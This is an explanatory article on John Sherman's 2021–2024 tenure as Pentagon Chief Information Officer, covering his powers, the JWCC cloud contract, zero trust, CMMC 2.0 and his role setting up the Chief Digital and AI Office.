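# John Sherman as Pentagon Chief Information Officer (2021–2024) and His Work with the Chief Digital and AI Office

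## What job did John Sherman hold, and what could he decide?

John Sherman is a former American intelligence official who served as Chief Information Officer (CIO) of the US Department of Defense from December 2021 until the end of June 2024. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) He had been acting CIO for eight months of 2021. The CIO is the Defense Secretary's principal adviser on information technology, cybersecurity, communications and radio spectrum. Sherman's main programmes were a shared cloud-computing contract, a security design called zero trust, and a scheme to verify that defence contractors protect sensitive data. For four months in 2022 he also led the new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which took over the department's work on data and AI.

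The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer for the most part doesn't run its computers, despite the title. Much of what Sherman could and couldn't do in the job follows from that.

### The CIO's powers and their limits

Under section 142 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the CIO is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent and who reports directly to the Secretary of Defense. The job covers the design of the department's networks and cybersecurity, policy on satellite navigation and timing (mainly GPS), and policy on the electromagnetic spectrum, meaning the radio frequencies that radars, radios and phones must share. In most of these areas, the CIO writes policy and standards, while other people buy and operate the equipment.

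The main exception is the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), over which the CIO has "authority, direction, and control", the Pentagon's phrase for being in charge of an organisation. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. John Sherman*, given before his confirmation hearing in October 2021, Sherman said DISA supplies the department's worldwide communications backbone. Every military service, defence agency and combatant command (the joint headquarters that direct operations) uses DISA. The CIO has the same authority over some of the National Security Agency's cybersecurity work.

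The Army, Navy and Air Force departments each have their own CIO. Under the U.S. Code (2011), that CIO reviews the department's technology budget requests, checks its systems against government and Pentagon standards and makes sure they work with other systems. Sherman could talk to these CIOs directly, but his instructions to a military department had to go through its secretary. The directive that defines his job, the Department of Defense's *DoD Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO)* (2014), sets this rule and normally routes instructions to the combatant commands through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

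The directive gives the CIO no operational responsibility for cyber missions, defensive or offensive. US Cyber Command directs the daily defence of the networks, following strategy and policy that the CIO develops. James Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee on cyber and information systems, thought this arrangement was muddled. The House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Cybersecurity, and Information Assurance* (2021) records his remarks at a June 2021 hearing. He said that if someone asked the Secretary who keeps the networks safe, the Secretary could name the CIO, the head of Cyber Command or the chiefs of the services, and technically none of those answers would be wrong.

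The CIO sets standards for information technology, and no military department or defence agency may develop or buy technology that fails to comply with them. It is less clear how far Sherman meant to use this power. Senators asked whether he would consider requiring the whole department to adopt a common set of Microsoft security tools, which only the Navy was then buying in full. He replied that he had the legal authority to require this, but he did not promise to do so, and pointed instead to a process for setting and testing a common security baseline. In the same answers, he spoke of "holding a hard line where necessary" with other CIOs while staying flexible.

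### Budget certification

The CIO's other means of influence was money. In June 2021 Representative Scott Franklin said information technology and cyber spending made up roughly 7 per cent of the defence budget, and most of that money sits with the military departments and agencies rather than with the CIO. Sherman told senators that synchronising this decentralised activity was a key challenge in cybersecurity. A CIO who owns few programmes can publish an excellent strategy that fails because the Army or the Navy has not funded it.

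At other large federal agencies, the CIO approves the agency's technology budget request. Under *40 U.S.C. § 11319 Resources, Planning, and Portfolio Management*, the Pentagon's CIO only reviews the request and makes recommendations to the Secretary. A 2017 law, in force since January 2019, partly closed this gap by giving the CIO the power of budget certification, which means reviewing the technology budgets of the military departments and defence agencies and judging whether they are adequate. The same law gave the CIO power over standards and made the post subject to Senate confirmation.

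Sherman's *Defense in a Digital Era* (2023), his written statement for a House hearing on 9 March 2023, sets out the yearly cycle:

1. The CIO sends the department's components a document, the Capability Programming Guidance, that lists the areas of investment he intends to examine.
2. The components build their budgets, using this document alongside the department's general budget guidance.
3. The CIO's office assesses the proposed budgets against the priorities in its guidance and identifies capabilities at risk.
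4. The office works with the components to deal with those risks in future budgets.

By that date the office had completed five rounds, beginning with the budget for fiscal year 2020.

The last step makes the process slow, since a weakness that the CIO finds this year may have to wait for next year's money. Components must send their proposals to the CIO before they go to the Comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer. By 31 January the CIO reports to the Secretary on whether each proposal is adequate, and by 31 March the Secretary must tell Congress which ones the CIO declined to certify and what he proposes to do about them. The CIO cannot use this procedure to block a budget or move money. A refusal to certify probably puts pressure on a service mainly through the threat of embarrassment, because the service can expect Congress to hear that it has underfunded its networks.

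Sherman called the certification power "invaluable" in his answers to the Senate. In his 2023 statement, he gave the example of the Strategic Cybersecurity Program, which protects weapon systems and critical infrastructure against hacking. Other officials ran the program, but Sherman's office used certification to check that the components were paying for the necessary fixes.

Two years earlier, Langevin had pointed out that parts of the department were also requesting technology money outside the normal budget process. Commands and other components send Congress lists of items left out of the President's budget, and in 2021 the 17 lists included $1.2 billion of technology requests. Langevin asked why the components had not given these needs a higher priority in the normal budget. Sherman answered that he had certified a good budget, sufficient for the department's modernisation priorities,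 and that he would work to stop such requests from arriving outside the process. Both men could be right, if an "adequate" budget is one that covers the CIO's stated priorities but not everything a commander considers critical.

Inconsistent accounting also made it hard to judge whether the cybersecurity budget was adequate. Langevin complained that the Air Force counted tools for managing laptops and other devices as cybersecurity spending, while the Navy did not. Sherman conceded that the department's headline cybersecurity figure, about $5.5 billion, left out some security spending, such as features that came with its Microsoft office software.

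### How Sherman got the job

Before he took the post, Sherman had used technology more than he had built it. He served as an Army air defence officer, then became an imagery analyst in 1997 and studied Iraq's Republican Guard, as he recalled in *From Building 213 to the Pentagon*, a DefenseScoop interview he gave as he was leaving office. In 2014 he became one of two deputy directors of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works with publicly available information, and began experimenting with commercial cloud services there.

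From 2017 to 2020, Sherman was CIO of the intelligence community. This experience best explains his appointment, because the intelligence community had the Pentagon's problem on a smaller scale, with many agencies each attached to its own systems. He inherited an expensive plan for a single computer desktop that analysts could use at any agency, concluded that it would never work at full scale, and replaced it with common standards for separate systems. He also started a purchase of cloud services from several vendors, which he later acknowledged was the model for the Pentagon's own. He moved to the Defense Department as principal deputy CIO in June 2020 and succeeded Dana Deasy as acting CIO in January 2021.

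President Joe Biden nominated Sherman for the permanent post on Thursday 16 September 2021, judging by a report published the next day, *John Sherman Nominated for DoD CIO Post* (Edwards, 2021). The Senate confirmed him on 14 December and he took the oath on 17 December, according to GovCon Wire's *John Sherman Starts Full-Time CIO Role at Pentagon* (2021).

The same article says he had been acting CIO for the previous 11 months, which is almost certainly wrong. In Nextgov's *Biden Names His Pick for Permanent Defense CIO* (2021), a Pentagon spokesperson said that Sherman would step down as acting chief during the confirmation process and that Kelly Fletcher would perform the duties. Washington Technology's *White House nominates John Sherman for DOD CIO* (2021) reported the same plan, with the department's chief information security officer, David McKeown, filling in as principal deputy.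 News items that 16th Air Force listed in October 2021 identify Fletcher as the official performing the CIO's duties, so the plan went ahead. In his opening statement to the Senate committee on 28 October, Sherman (2021) said he had been acting CIO for eight months, which fits January to September.

So Fletcher ran the office that autumn, which affects who should get credit or blame for what happened then. Sherman told senators that he had recused himself from the new cloud procurement since his nomination. The department launched CMMC 2.0, its revised cybersecurity scheme for contractors, in November, before he was back in charge.

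### What he inherited, and his standing with Congress

Sherman's office faced several problems when he took over in January 2021. Weeks earlier, investigators had uncovered the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached US government agencies through a tampered update to widely used network software. Litigation was delaying JEDI, the department's planned single-vendor cloud contract. At the June 2021 hearing, Franklin said he understood that software without current security fixes could stay on the Pentagon's network for 120 days, and Sherman agreed that this was "probably too long". Deasy had failed to get approval for more engineers, though Sherman told senators that the office had enough staff.

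At that hearing, Sherman's first before the House committee, Langevin began his questions by criticizing the summary of the technology and cyber budget that the department gives to Congress. An earlier edition had 30 pages. The new one had six, and he thought only two contained anything of substance. He added that part of the accompanying budget overview was nearly a carbon copy of the 2020 text, and that he would have called it plagiarism if a high school student had written it. Sherman attributed some of the missing pages to a marking that restricts the release of sensitive but unclassified information. He made no excuse for the copying, saying "I will own this", and promised to do better.

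Eleven months later, on 18 May 2022, Langevin returned to the subject unprompted in his opening remarks, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He credited Sherman and his team with "a remarkable transformation" in transparency, and commended them for answering congressional inquiries faster and delivering legally required reports on time. The praise carries weight because Langevin had made the complaint himself, but he did not claim that the services had started to classify their spending in the same way. Jim Banks, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was less enthusiastic. He saw progress but thought much work remained, and he was disappointed by delays in the replacement cloud contract.

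### Spectrum and slow computers

Sherman also spent a good deal of time on two less visible duties, one of which was radio spectrum. The telecoms industry wanted more mid-band frequencies for 5G, and the armed forces operated radars in them. The department had vacated, or was vacating, the frequencies from 3,450 to 3,650 megahertz. The neighbouring band, from 3,100 to 3,450, was harder. In 2021 Sherman hoped to share it, and he gave the example of a Navy cruiser in Norfolk, Virginia, that needs its powerful radar only on certain days of the month. He suggested that the ship and the commercial users could work out an arrangement for those days.

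By March 2023 Sherman was arguing more strongly against giving up the band. The department estimated that hundreds of radars on land, at sea and in the air depended on it, and that moving them out would take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The department had an obvious interest in keeping the frequencies, and it was also conducting the study of whether they could be shared, which was due to the Department of Commerce by September 2023. When Sherman left, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks counted the spectrum-sharing assessment among his main achievements.

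In autumn 2021, his office took over from the Joint Staff the job of coordinating the military's own use of the spectrum, including electronic warfare. Sherman told Langevin's subcommittee that the work couldn't be heavily centralised but that someone had to "quarterback" it. He would rely on the services and commands to do most of it.

Sherman's other duty was to deal with slow office computers. He set up an office to improve what he called user experience, and in his 2023 statement he promised investment to cut network delays and replace ageing technology. Part of the problem was that the defence agencies and their smaller counterparts, the field activities, ran 26 separate networks. The department planned to merge these into one unclassified and one classified network. By March 2023 three of the agencies and field activities had moved 700 users at six sites. Another 96,000 users, at more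 than 470 sites, were due to move between fiscal years 2023 and 2026.

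## What did he change in cloud computing and cybersecurity?

Sherman's three main programmes depended on others to very different degrees. DISA, which he controlled, managed the cloud contract. Zero trust required every military department and defence agency to rebuild its own networks, largely with its own money. The contractor scheme needed new federal regulations and the cooperation of tens of thousands of companies. When he left in June 2024, only the cloud contract was in full use.

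### Cloud computing: from JEDI to JWCC

Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power from a company instead of buying and running the machines. By 2021 parts of the Pentagon already did this, but the department had no contract that all of them could use. The JEDI contract was supposed to fill that gap. The department chose Microsoft as the single supplier in 2019, Amazon sued, and the case was still unresolved when Sherman took over in January 2021.

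About six months later he recommended cancelling JEDI. He told DefenseScoop that the department had been "fighting and dying on a hill not worth fighting and dying on", and that the litigation was spending everyone's energy on the wrong goals. He also had an alternative in the intelligence community's cloud purchase, which was split among Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM in 2020. Choosing several companies leaves fewer losing bidders with a reason to sue, and no company protested when the Pentagon awarded JEDI's replacement.

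That replacement, JWCC, went to Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation* gives JWCC's ceiling, the most the department may spend, as $9 billion. The companies are not guaranteed anything close to that amount. A Pentagon office that needs cloud services describes them in a task order, the four companies normally compete for it, and the office pays the winner.

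In his written statement of March 2023, Sherman said the companies would offer equivalent services at commercial prices for unclassified, secret and top secret work, with controlled ways of moving data between the three levels. He said they would also supply computing close to the fighting, at the "tactical edge", and gave the examples of an island in the western Pacific and a ship at sea.

The department had planned to award JWCC in April 2022, but that March it moved the date to December. Sherman said the original schedule had underestimated how long it would take to evaluate proposals from four companies. At the March 2023 hearing Mike Gallagher, the subcommittee's chairman, said the department seemed to have "just lost the last 2 and a half years". Sherman largely agreed, saying that buying a cloud should not take the US government this many years and that Xi Jinping would get one very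 quickly if he asked. But he said the department had not stood still, because the military services had been running their own clouds in the meantime, such as the Air Force's Cloud One, and JWCC could draw on what they had learned.

Sherman can fairly be blamed for an unrealistic schedule, but most of the remaining delay came from the JEDI dispute, which he inherited and ended. In September 2020, two and a half years before the hearing, Dana Deasy was CIO and JEDI was already in court. About 17 months passed between JEDI's cancellation in July 2021 and the JWCC award in December 2022, including the eight months by which the award missed its April target. Sherman had also recused himself from the purchase for part of that time.

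By June 2024 the department had placed more than 80 orders under JWCC. DefenseScoop put their value at over $700 million. The customers included the office that manages the F-35 fighter. JWCC had also led to a project for small cloud sites, which Sherman called lily pads, near possible conflicts. One was running at Pearl Harbor, another was due to open in Japan, and officials were looking for a location in Europe.

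Sherman thought the contract had flaws. Before leaving, he ordered a review of what had gone wrong, and he wondered whether the next version could make software sold as an online service easier to manage.

In September 2026 the Pentagon was still using JWCC. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports that the department had committed about $1 billion through it, roughly a ninth of the ceiling after nearly four years. The contract ended the department's reliance on a single winner, but Amazon had received 55 per cent of the money and Microsoft 28 per cent, leaving 17 per cent for Google and Oracle together.

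The successor contract is also late. Officials first planned to invite bids in the first quarter of 2026, and DISA's *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025) then gave a date between April and June. DISA published the final request in September, with bids due on 6 October. The new contract is for very large cloud companies and is worth up to $21.6 billion over as many as ten years. A companion contract will cover other software and platforms, with a tier reserved for small businesses and newer firms. DISA expects to request bids for it in early 2027 and choose the winners in the third quarter of that year. The companion contract is probably the bigger change, because only four companies could be prime contractors under Sherman's contract.

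### Zero trust

Suppose an attacker steals the login of a clerk in a supply office. On a traditional network, most of the defences are at the perimeter, so once the attacker gets past the firewall and login page with the stolen password, the network treats them as a trusted insider. The attacker can then find an engineering office's server and try to copy its files without proving their identity again. Security specialists call this lateral movement.

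A supply clerk's stolen password might still get an attacker into a zero trust network, but the system checks the user's identity, the device and the account's permissions again at every further request. A request for engineering files fails because a supply clerk has no reason to read them. The system also records each attempt, so it can detect when the clerk's account suddenly tries dozens of unfamiliar servers and cut off its access. The attacker may still steal whatever the clerk was allowed to see, so zero trust limits the damage from a break-in more than it prevents one. Sherman told the House subcommittee to imagine that "the burglar is already in the house" and that the task was to stop him from moving between rooms.

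Sherman did not originate the idea of zero trust. A law enacted on 27 December 2021, ten days after he took his oath, required the CIO and the head of Cyber Command to write a zero trust strategy for the whole department. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) gives the deadline as 27 September 2022. Sherman's office set up a team to run the work in January 2022 and released the strategy on 21 October, about three weeks late.

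The strategy sets two levels:

- **Target level** is the minimum for the entire department. It consists of 91 activities, such as dividing networks into small segments and connecting systems to a common identity service. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* gives its deadline as 30 September 2027, the last day of the fiscal year.
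- **Advanced level** adds another 61 activities, for 152 in all. It applies only to systems and data that need stronger protection.

Each component then had to write a plan with a schedule and costs. Sherman could use budget certification to press them to fund the plans, but the components had to carry out the plans themselves.

DISA developed a package called Thunderdome that other parts of the department could adopt instead of designing everything themselves. It controls access to applications and data, including applications in a commercial cloud. DISA installed it at 15 sites in 2023 and planned 60 for 2024. That was quick by Pentagon standards, but a site with Thunderdome has not necessarily completed all 91 activities.

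Sherman was optimistic about the zero trust deadline. He told a symposium that the department was "looking really good, on track" to reach target level, according to MilitarySpot. In a June 2024 interview with SIGNAL Media, *DoD CIO Sherman Leaves Legacy for the Department as He Steps Down*, he said the department would have zero trust on its unclassified and secret networks by 2027.

The numbers published after he left are much less encouraging. By February 2025, the 58 components had completed 14 per cent of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the zero trust office, said the department was doing well but was not "anywhere close to being done".

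At that point 28 months had passed since the strategy and 31 remained. To finish on time, the components would have to work more than five times as fast as before. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because their plans were not due until October 2023 and large technical projects often finish many tasks near the end. Even so, 14 per cent is hard to reconcile with "on track", unless the phrase meant only that the plans existed.

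The inspector general's staff examined 11 of the 45 component plans and found that four lacked elements required by law. One of the four organisations, the Defense Legal Services Agency, had not submitted a plan. Some officials explained that they first had to find out what equipment they owned. GAO (2025), the audit agency of Congress, also reviewed 24 of the department's business technology programmes and found that four had no plan to adopt zero trust by the deadline.

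More seriously, the inspector general also found that by April 2025 the zero trust office had not finished its policies for weapon systems, infrastructure or operational technology (the hardware and software that run physical equipment). The office's director said it was still researching which solutions would work for them. The law covers these systems as well as office networks, so the department could meet Sherman's goal for its unclassified and secret networks and still leave much of what Congress asked for undone. The acting CIO agreed to speed up the missing policies.

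In March 2026, MeriTalk reported that the department was still pushing to meet the 2027 deadline (Duncan, 2026). Sherman left the department with a strategy, a dedicated office and a working product, Thunderdome. Based on the 2025 figures, it is doubtful that the components can finish the remaining work by September 2027.

### CMMC 2.0 and the defence contractors

Sherman told Congress that China, Russia and others were trying to take defence companies' plans and blueprints. Contracts already required companies to protect such data, but the department mostly took their word that they were doing so, even though companies seeking contracts had an incentive to overstate their security.

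The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were protecting sensitive defense information. Companies objected to the cost and complexity, and in November 2021 the department announced CMMC 2.0, a simpler version with three levels instead of five. Sherman was not running the CIO's office that month, so he inherited both the scheme and its redesign, and his job was to turn them into enforceable rules.

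A company's level depends on the kind of information it handles. The Department of War's description of the programme covers the two lower levels, and SecurityWeek describes the highest.

| Level | Information protected | Security requirements | Assessment as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: non-public information that a company receives or produces under a contract | 15 | The company assesses itself every year |
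| 2 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive data that the government must safeguard although it is not secret | 110 | Every three years, by the company itself or an authorised outside assessor |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that needs protection from skilled, persistent hackers | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

The department expected 35 per cent of defence contractors to need an outside assessment at CMMC Level 2 and only 2 per cent to be able to assess themselves at that level, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* puts the number needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000.

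In May 2022 the department expected to put CMMC 2.0 into contracts as early as summer 2023, but it missed that date by more than two years. The scheme needed two regulations. Sherman's office handled the one that set up the programme, which the department proposed in December 2023 and completed in October 2024, four months after he left. The Pentagon's acquisition office led the one that put the requirements into contracts, which took effect on 10 November 2025. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* describes implementation as largely on hold throughout 2022, 2023 and much of 2024, nearly all of Sherman's time as confirmed CIO.

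Sherman had more immediate control over how the Pentagon dealt with these companies. Gallagher said he knew of at least six offices under the Defense Secretary that claimed some leading role in protecting them. Sherman replied that there were more, "12 to 13, depending upon how we count it", including the agencies that manage contracts and handle security clearances. A small company might receive a warning, an offer of help and a demand from three offices that had not spoken to one another.

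Sherman brought the offices together in one room, and his acting deputy then held monthly meetings to coordinate them. When Gallagher asked whether he considered himself the leader of this council, Sherman said yes. The reform was sensible but modest, since a monthly meeting does not merge any offices or take away their powers. Another member, Nick LaLota, pointed out that a contractor cybersecurity plan Congress had ordered in a 2020 law had arrived two years late. Sherman said the requirement had "absolutely" motivated change, but that the department had to keep doing better.

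Sherman said he understood small companies' worries about the burden of CMMC because he had grown up around a small family business in South Texas. In a July 2026 memo quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, the Pentagon said "prohibitive compliance costs", a shortage of assessors and complex timelines were making small businesses opt out of its contracts. Opting out might be reasonable for a company with only a few Pentagon orders.

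The disagreement is partly over which costs to count. Sherman argued that the security standards "already contractually apply" to firms that handle sensitive data. On that view, only the assessment is a new expense, and a firm facing a huge bill may be paying for protections it promised years ago. This is a good argument for verification, but the Pentagon still loses a useful product if the firm leaves.

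Shaw's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* describes a 2025 audit in which the Pentagon's inspector general found critical weaknesses in how the department authorised outside assessors. In March 2026, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* urged the department to address external factors that could impede the programme. According to Butzel's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report*, these included a shortage of assessors and the risk that small firms might quit the defence market. GAO's criticism was mainly about planning for those risks, as it found that the department had most elements of a sound implementation strategy.

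The first phase, which began in November 2025, required self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that step on 13 July. In the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), officials again cited the cost to companies and ordered a 60-day review. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that a companion memo required contracting staff to remove requirements for outside assessment at Level 2 and government assessment at Level 3 from new solicitations and existing contracts.

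Companies must still protect the data and assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them. But for most firms at Level 2, the suspension removes the independent check that was the main reason for creating CMMC.

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because the respondents included those who would have to pay. Kirsten Davies, the CIO at the time, wanted a scheme that relied less on assessments at a single point in time. Her concern was reasonable, since a company can pass an inspection and let its security lapse a month later. Companies also complained that Pentagon offices marked sensitive information inconsistently, which makes it hard for contractors to know what to protect.

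Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon CIO, disagreed, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. By late October the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

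## How did he share the work with the new AI office, and what happened after he left?

From 1 February 2022 until Craig Martell took over in June, Sherman set up and ran the CDAO while also running his own office. According to Langevin, most of the new office's duties had previously belonged to the CIO.

### How the CDAO began

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, created the office through two memos, dated 8 December 2021 and 1 February 2022 and published together as the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). She merged four existing groups:

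- the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which developed AI for the whole department
- the Defense Digital Service, a team of software developers
- the staff of the Chief Data Officer, who sets rules for managing and sharing data
- the team behind Advana, a data analysis platform that had belonged to the Comptroller.

The December memo covered only the first three, and Hicks added Advana in February. The case for the merger was that AI models depend on good data, but the data and AI staff worked in different offices. The combined organisation had about 250 people, more than half with technical backgrounds.

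Hicks had the chief digital and AI officer report directly to her, and through her to the Secretary. She also gave the office more practical powers than a CIO normally has. Two years later, Martell (2024) explained in his written testimony, *Statement for the Record*, that comparable Pentagon officials concentrate almost entirely on policy, whereas the CDAO was also expected "to do and deliver". The office inherited the AI center's authority to buy technology, and other parts of the department could use its contracts. It could also see all of the department's data.

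Sherman got the acting job because nobody else was ready to take it. FedScoop's *John Sherman tapped to be acting chief digital and AI officer* quotes a senior official as saying that the department had identified some candidates but had not chosen one. Congress had moved the AI center from the CIO to the deputy secretary in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, and Sherman's appointment put the CIO in charge of it again.

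Hicks appointed Sherman to the acting post on 1 February, and he held it until Martell arrived in June, though he later told Congress that he had held it "last summer". Russia invaded Ukraine about three weeks into his term, and Sherman said the Advana team helped the US commands responsible for Europe and for military transport.

Martell had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft and taught the subject at the Naval Postgraduate School. Before Martell arrived, Sherman had arranged the office under five deputies, with a separate unit for responsible AI. Sherman said the structure looked much like that of his own office.

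### Who was supposed to do what

Sherman described the division of work to the House Armed Services Committee's technology subcommittee on 18 May 2022. The CIO would keep cybersecurity, cloud computing, networks and "transport", meaning the links that carry data between sites. The CDAO would take strategy, policy and governance for data, analytics and AI. It would also help set requirements, so that the people building AI could tell the CIO what computing they needed.

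This is clear enough for a fibre-optic cable or an AI ethics policy, but less clear for shared tools, because Sherman also said the CDAO would provide infrastructure and services for the whole department. Advana, for example, is both a data tool and a large computing platform that many offices depend on. It had more than 100,000 users by March 2024.

The Chief Data Officer's reporting line was a further complication. The 2020 defence act had moved that official's functions into the CIO's organisation, as the Department of Defense's *DOD's Chief Data Officer Aims to Deliver Data Reform* explains. Hicks could transfer the staff to the CDAO but could not override the law, so Dave Spirk, the Chief Data Officer at the time, still reported through the CIO while his staff were in the CDAO. This hardly mattered while Sherman ran both offices, but it would matter once they had different heads.

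Hicks asked the CDAO to draft a bill that would let the Chief Data Officer report to it directly. It is unclear whether Congress made that change. In the defence act for fiscal year 2024, Congress assigned some data work directly to the chief digital and AI officer, including an inventory of certain data on foreign cyberspace, according to GovWin's *Data and Analytics Provisions in the FY 2024 NDAA*. This suggests that Congress regarded the CDAO as responsible for data, but it does not show who the Chief Data Officer reports to.

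Much of the work of setting up the CDAO was correcting old documents. Margie Palmieri, Sherman's deputy at the CDAO, said a team was going through more than 40 founding documents that mentioned the old organisations or gave the CDAO's new duties to someone else. The team had also found about 21 working groups with some oversight of the same issues, and had begun to reduce their number.

Sherman was temporarily managing both offices when he testified before Langevin. Langevin supported having two offices because he thought no single leader could manage all of the department's technology, but he thought the split would work only if everyone, including Congress and allied countries, could tell which office was responsible for what.

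He also worried about the military departments. Each had a CIO, but none had an obvious counterpart to the chief digital and AI officer. If the CDAO went to the service CIOs for everything, their fairly small offices might have to answer two sets of demands from the Pentagon's central staff.

Sherman replied that the CDAO would start with the service CIOs because those relationships already worked, and that it would try not to overload them. This was a reasonable plan for data, since the services' chief data officers worked for their CIOs and already met in joint councils. He conceded that AI was harder because much of the services' AI work, but not all of it, went through their CIOs, and he said "we need to tighten that up". He left the details to Martell and Palmieri, so Langevin got no clear answer about who the CDAO's counterparts for AI would be.

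### An illustration: the data integration layer

The CDAO's data integration layer shows how much the two offices needed each other. The layer is part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to let commanders combine information from every service and from allies. The services keep their own systems, and the layer makes it possible to find and use the data in them.

In the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), the record of a hearing on 22 March 2024, Martell described two main components: a catalogue of what data exists and a set of interfaces through which one program can request data from another.

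Suppose that a headquarters in the Pacific wants a single map of fuel supplies, and that the Navy and the Air Force each record their own fuel in separate systems. (The fuel example is hypothetical.) Several things have to happen:

1. The fuel records have to sit in a cloud that the headquarters can reach. Cloud computing is the CIO's responsibility, and DISA manages the main contract.
2. The catalogue has to list the records and describe what they mean. One service might count all the fuel in its tanks, for example, while the other counts only what it can spare. This is the CDAO's work.
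3. The headquarters' mapping software requests the records through an interface, which the CDAO also provides.
4. Access controls check that the user may see them. When a congressman asked how to make data safely available, Martell deferred to his colleagues on using zero trust for this step.
5. Someone has to decide whether the services should share these records at all. That is a question of data policy, which the CDAO leads, but the services know best what their data is for.

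If the first or fourth step failed, the CDAO would have a good catalogue of data that nobody could safely use. The CIO also depended on the CDAO. Martell said AI could help the CIO's security staff by spotting unusual movements through a zero trust network.

Martell's office promised a first prototype by the end of May 2023 and asked for $54 million for the layer in fiscal year 2024. It tested the technology in four exercises during 2023, using live data and working military networks. After the last exercise, the department declared a "minimum viable capability", a basic version good enough to use.

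Gallagher was less impressed with progress on the wider effort. He said Indo-Pacific Command had pieced together its own network because no department-wide solution existed. Martell answered that the data layer underneath that network came from the CDAO, although the command had supplied some of it. He acknowledged that the latest experiment there had included some failures. So the layer was in use by early 2024 but still far from connecting the whole department.

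Representative Morgan Luttrell asked what power Martell had to direct the services in this work. Martell didn't want much, because he thought the central staff should set policy and control how systems exchange data while the services solved their own problems. The Defense Innovation Board's *Data Economy Study* (2024), published two months earlier by a panel of outside advisers, had recommended empowering the CDAO to lead effectively.

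In a written follow-up, Martell said his authority to build the layer came from an instruction in Hicks's February 2022 memo to "create enabling digital infrastructure and services". Staff in the two offices disagreed about what those words covered.

### How well did the two offices cooperate?

When they testified together, Martell called Sherman a close partner, and Sherman called Martell "a huge combat multiplier". Both had reason to be polite in that setting, so what their offices produced together is better evidence of how well they cooperated.

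The clearest joint product is a set of ten work roles for AI and data. A work role is a standard description of a type of job. The department assigns these roles to positions so it can count, for example, how many data scientists it has and needs. Sherman's office already kept a list of more than 70 such roles for cyber and digital staff. He said this detail let him spot shortages of particular skills and offer extra pay to attract people. Martell's team then started working out which parts of the department needed which AI and data roles, but in March 2024 the CDAO was still at an early stage of matching the roles to existing staff.

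The offices also planned to cooperate on budgets. In written answers after the March 2024 hearing, Sherman said the department planned guidance, with advice from the CDAO, on funding the computing power that AI needs. Martell deferred to Sherman and the head of DISA when the same congressman asked him about it, which suggests that he and Sherman agreed on who was responsible for computing power.

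The best evidence of friction between the two offices comes from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Officials from both offices, interviewed between January 2023 and June 2024, told the inspector general's staff that they disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" included, particularly for cloud systems that contain AI. Both offices were concerned that some of their responsibilities overlapped.

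A charter for the CDAO should have settled this. Hicks had wanted one ready for her approval by 1 June 2022, but two years later it was still a draft. Officials blamed the coordination it required across the department and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes policy. Neither reason suggests that Sherman's office was obstructing the charter. The delay meant that, for the rest of Sherman's tenure, the two offices had no agreed document to consult in a dispute.

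The review of old documents had also made little progress. The inspector general's staff found more than 60 documents that still assigned responsibilities to the four merged organisations. The draft charter and an accompanying instruction would have replaced or cancelled only six of them.

Relations improved somewhat during the evaluation. On 13 March 2024 the CDAO took over two data-sharing policies from the CIO, and officials in both offices agreed that the policies belonged with the CDAO. The offices also began work on a joint database of AI spending, partly to address concerns about overlapping budgets. But the policies moved 25 months after the CDAO opened, and it is hard to know whether they would have moved that spring without the inspector general's questions.

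The two offices seem to have worked well together on specific tasks while leaving the boundary between them unsettled. None of this shows that a project failed because they disagreed. Sherman deserves part of the blame for the unsettled boundary because he led both offices when the charter was supposed to be written, although Martell then had almost two years to finish it.

Some of the CDAO's trouble was internal. Gallagher asked Martell about reports of poor results in staff surveys. Martell said that merging four organisations with distinct cultures had upset people who wanted to continue their own projects. He admitted that at first he had prioritised getting things done over communicating with staff, and said he expected better results in the next survey.

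### New leaders and a new place for the CDAO

Martell left on 15 April 2024, and Radha Plumb, a senior official in the Pentagon's acquisition office, succeeded him. Sherman left at the end of June to become dean of the Bush School of Government and Public Service at Texas A&M University. Martell and Sherman had worked out the day-to-day relationship between their offices, and both left before the charter was finished.

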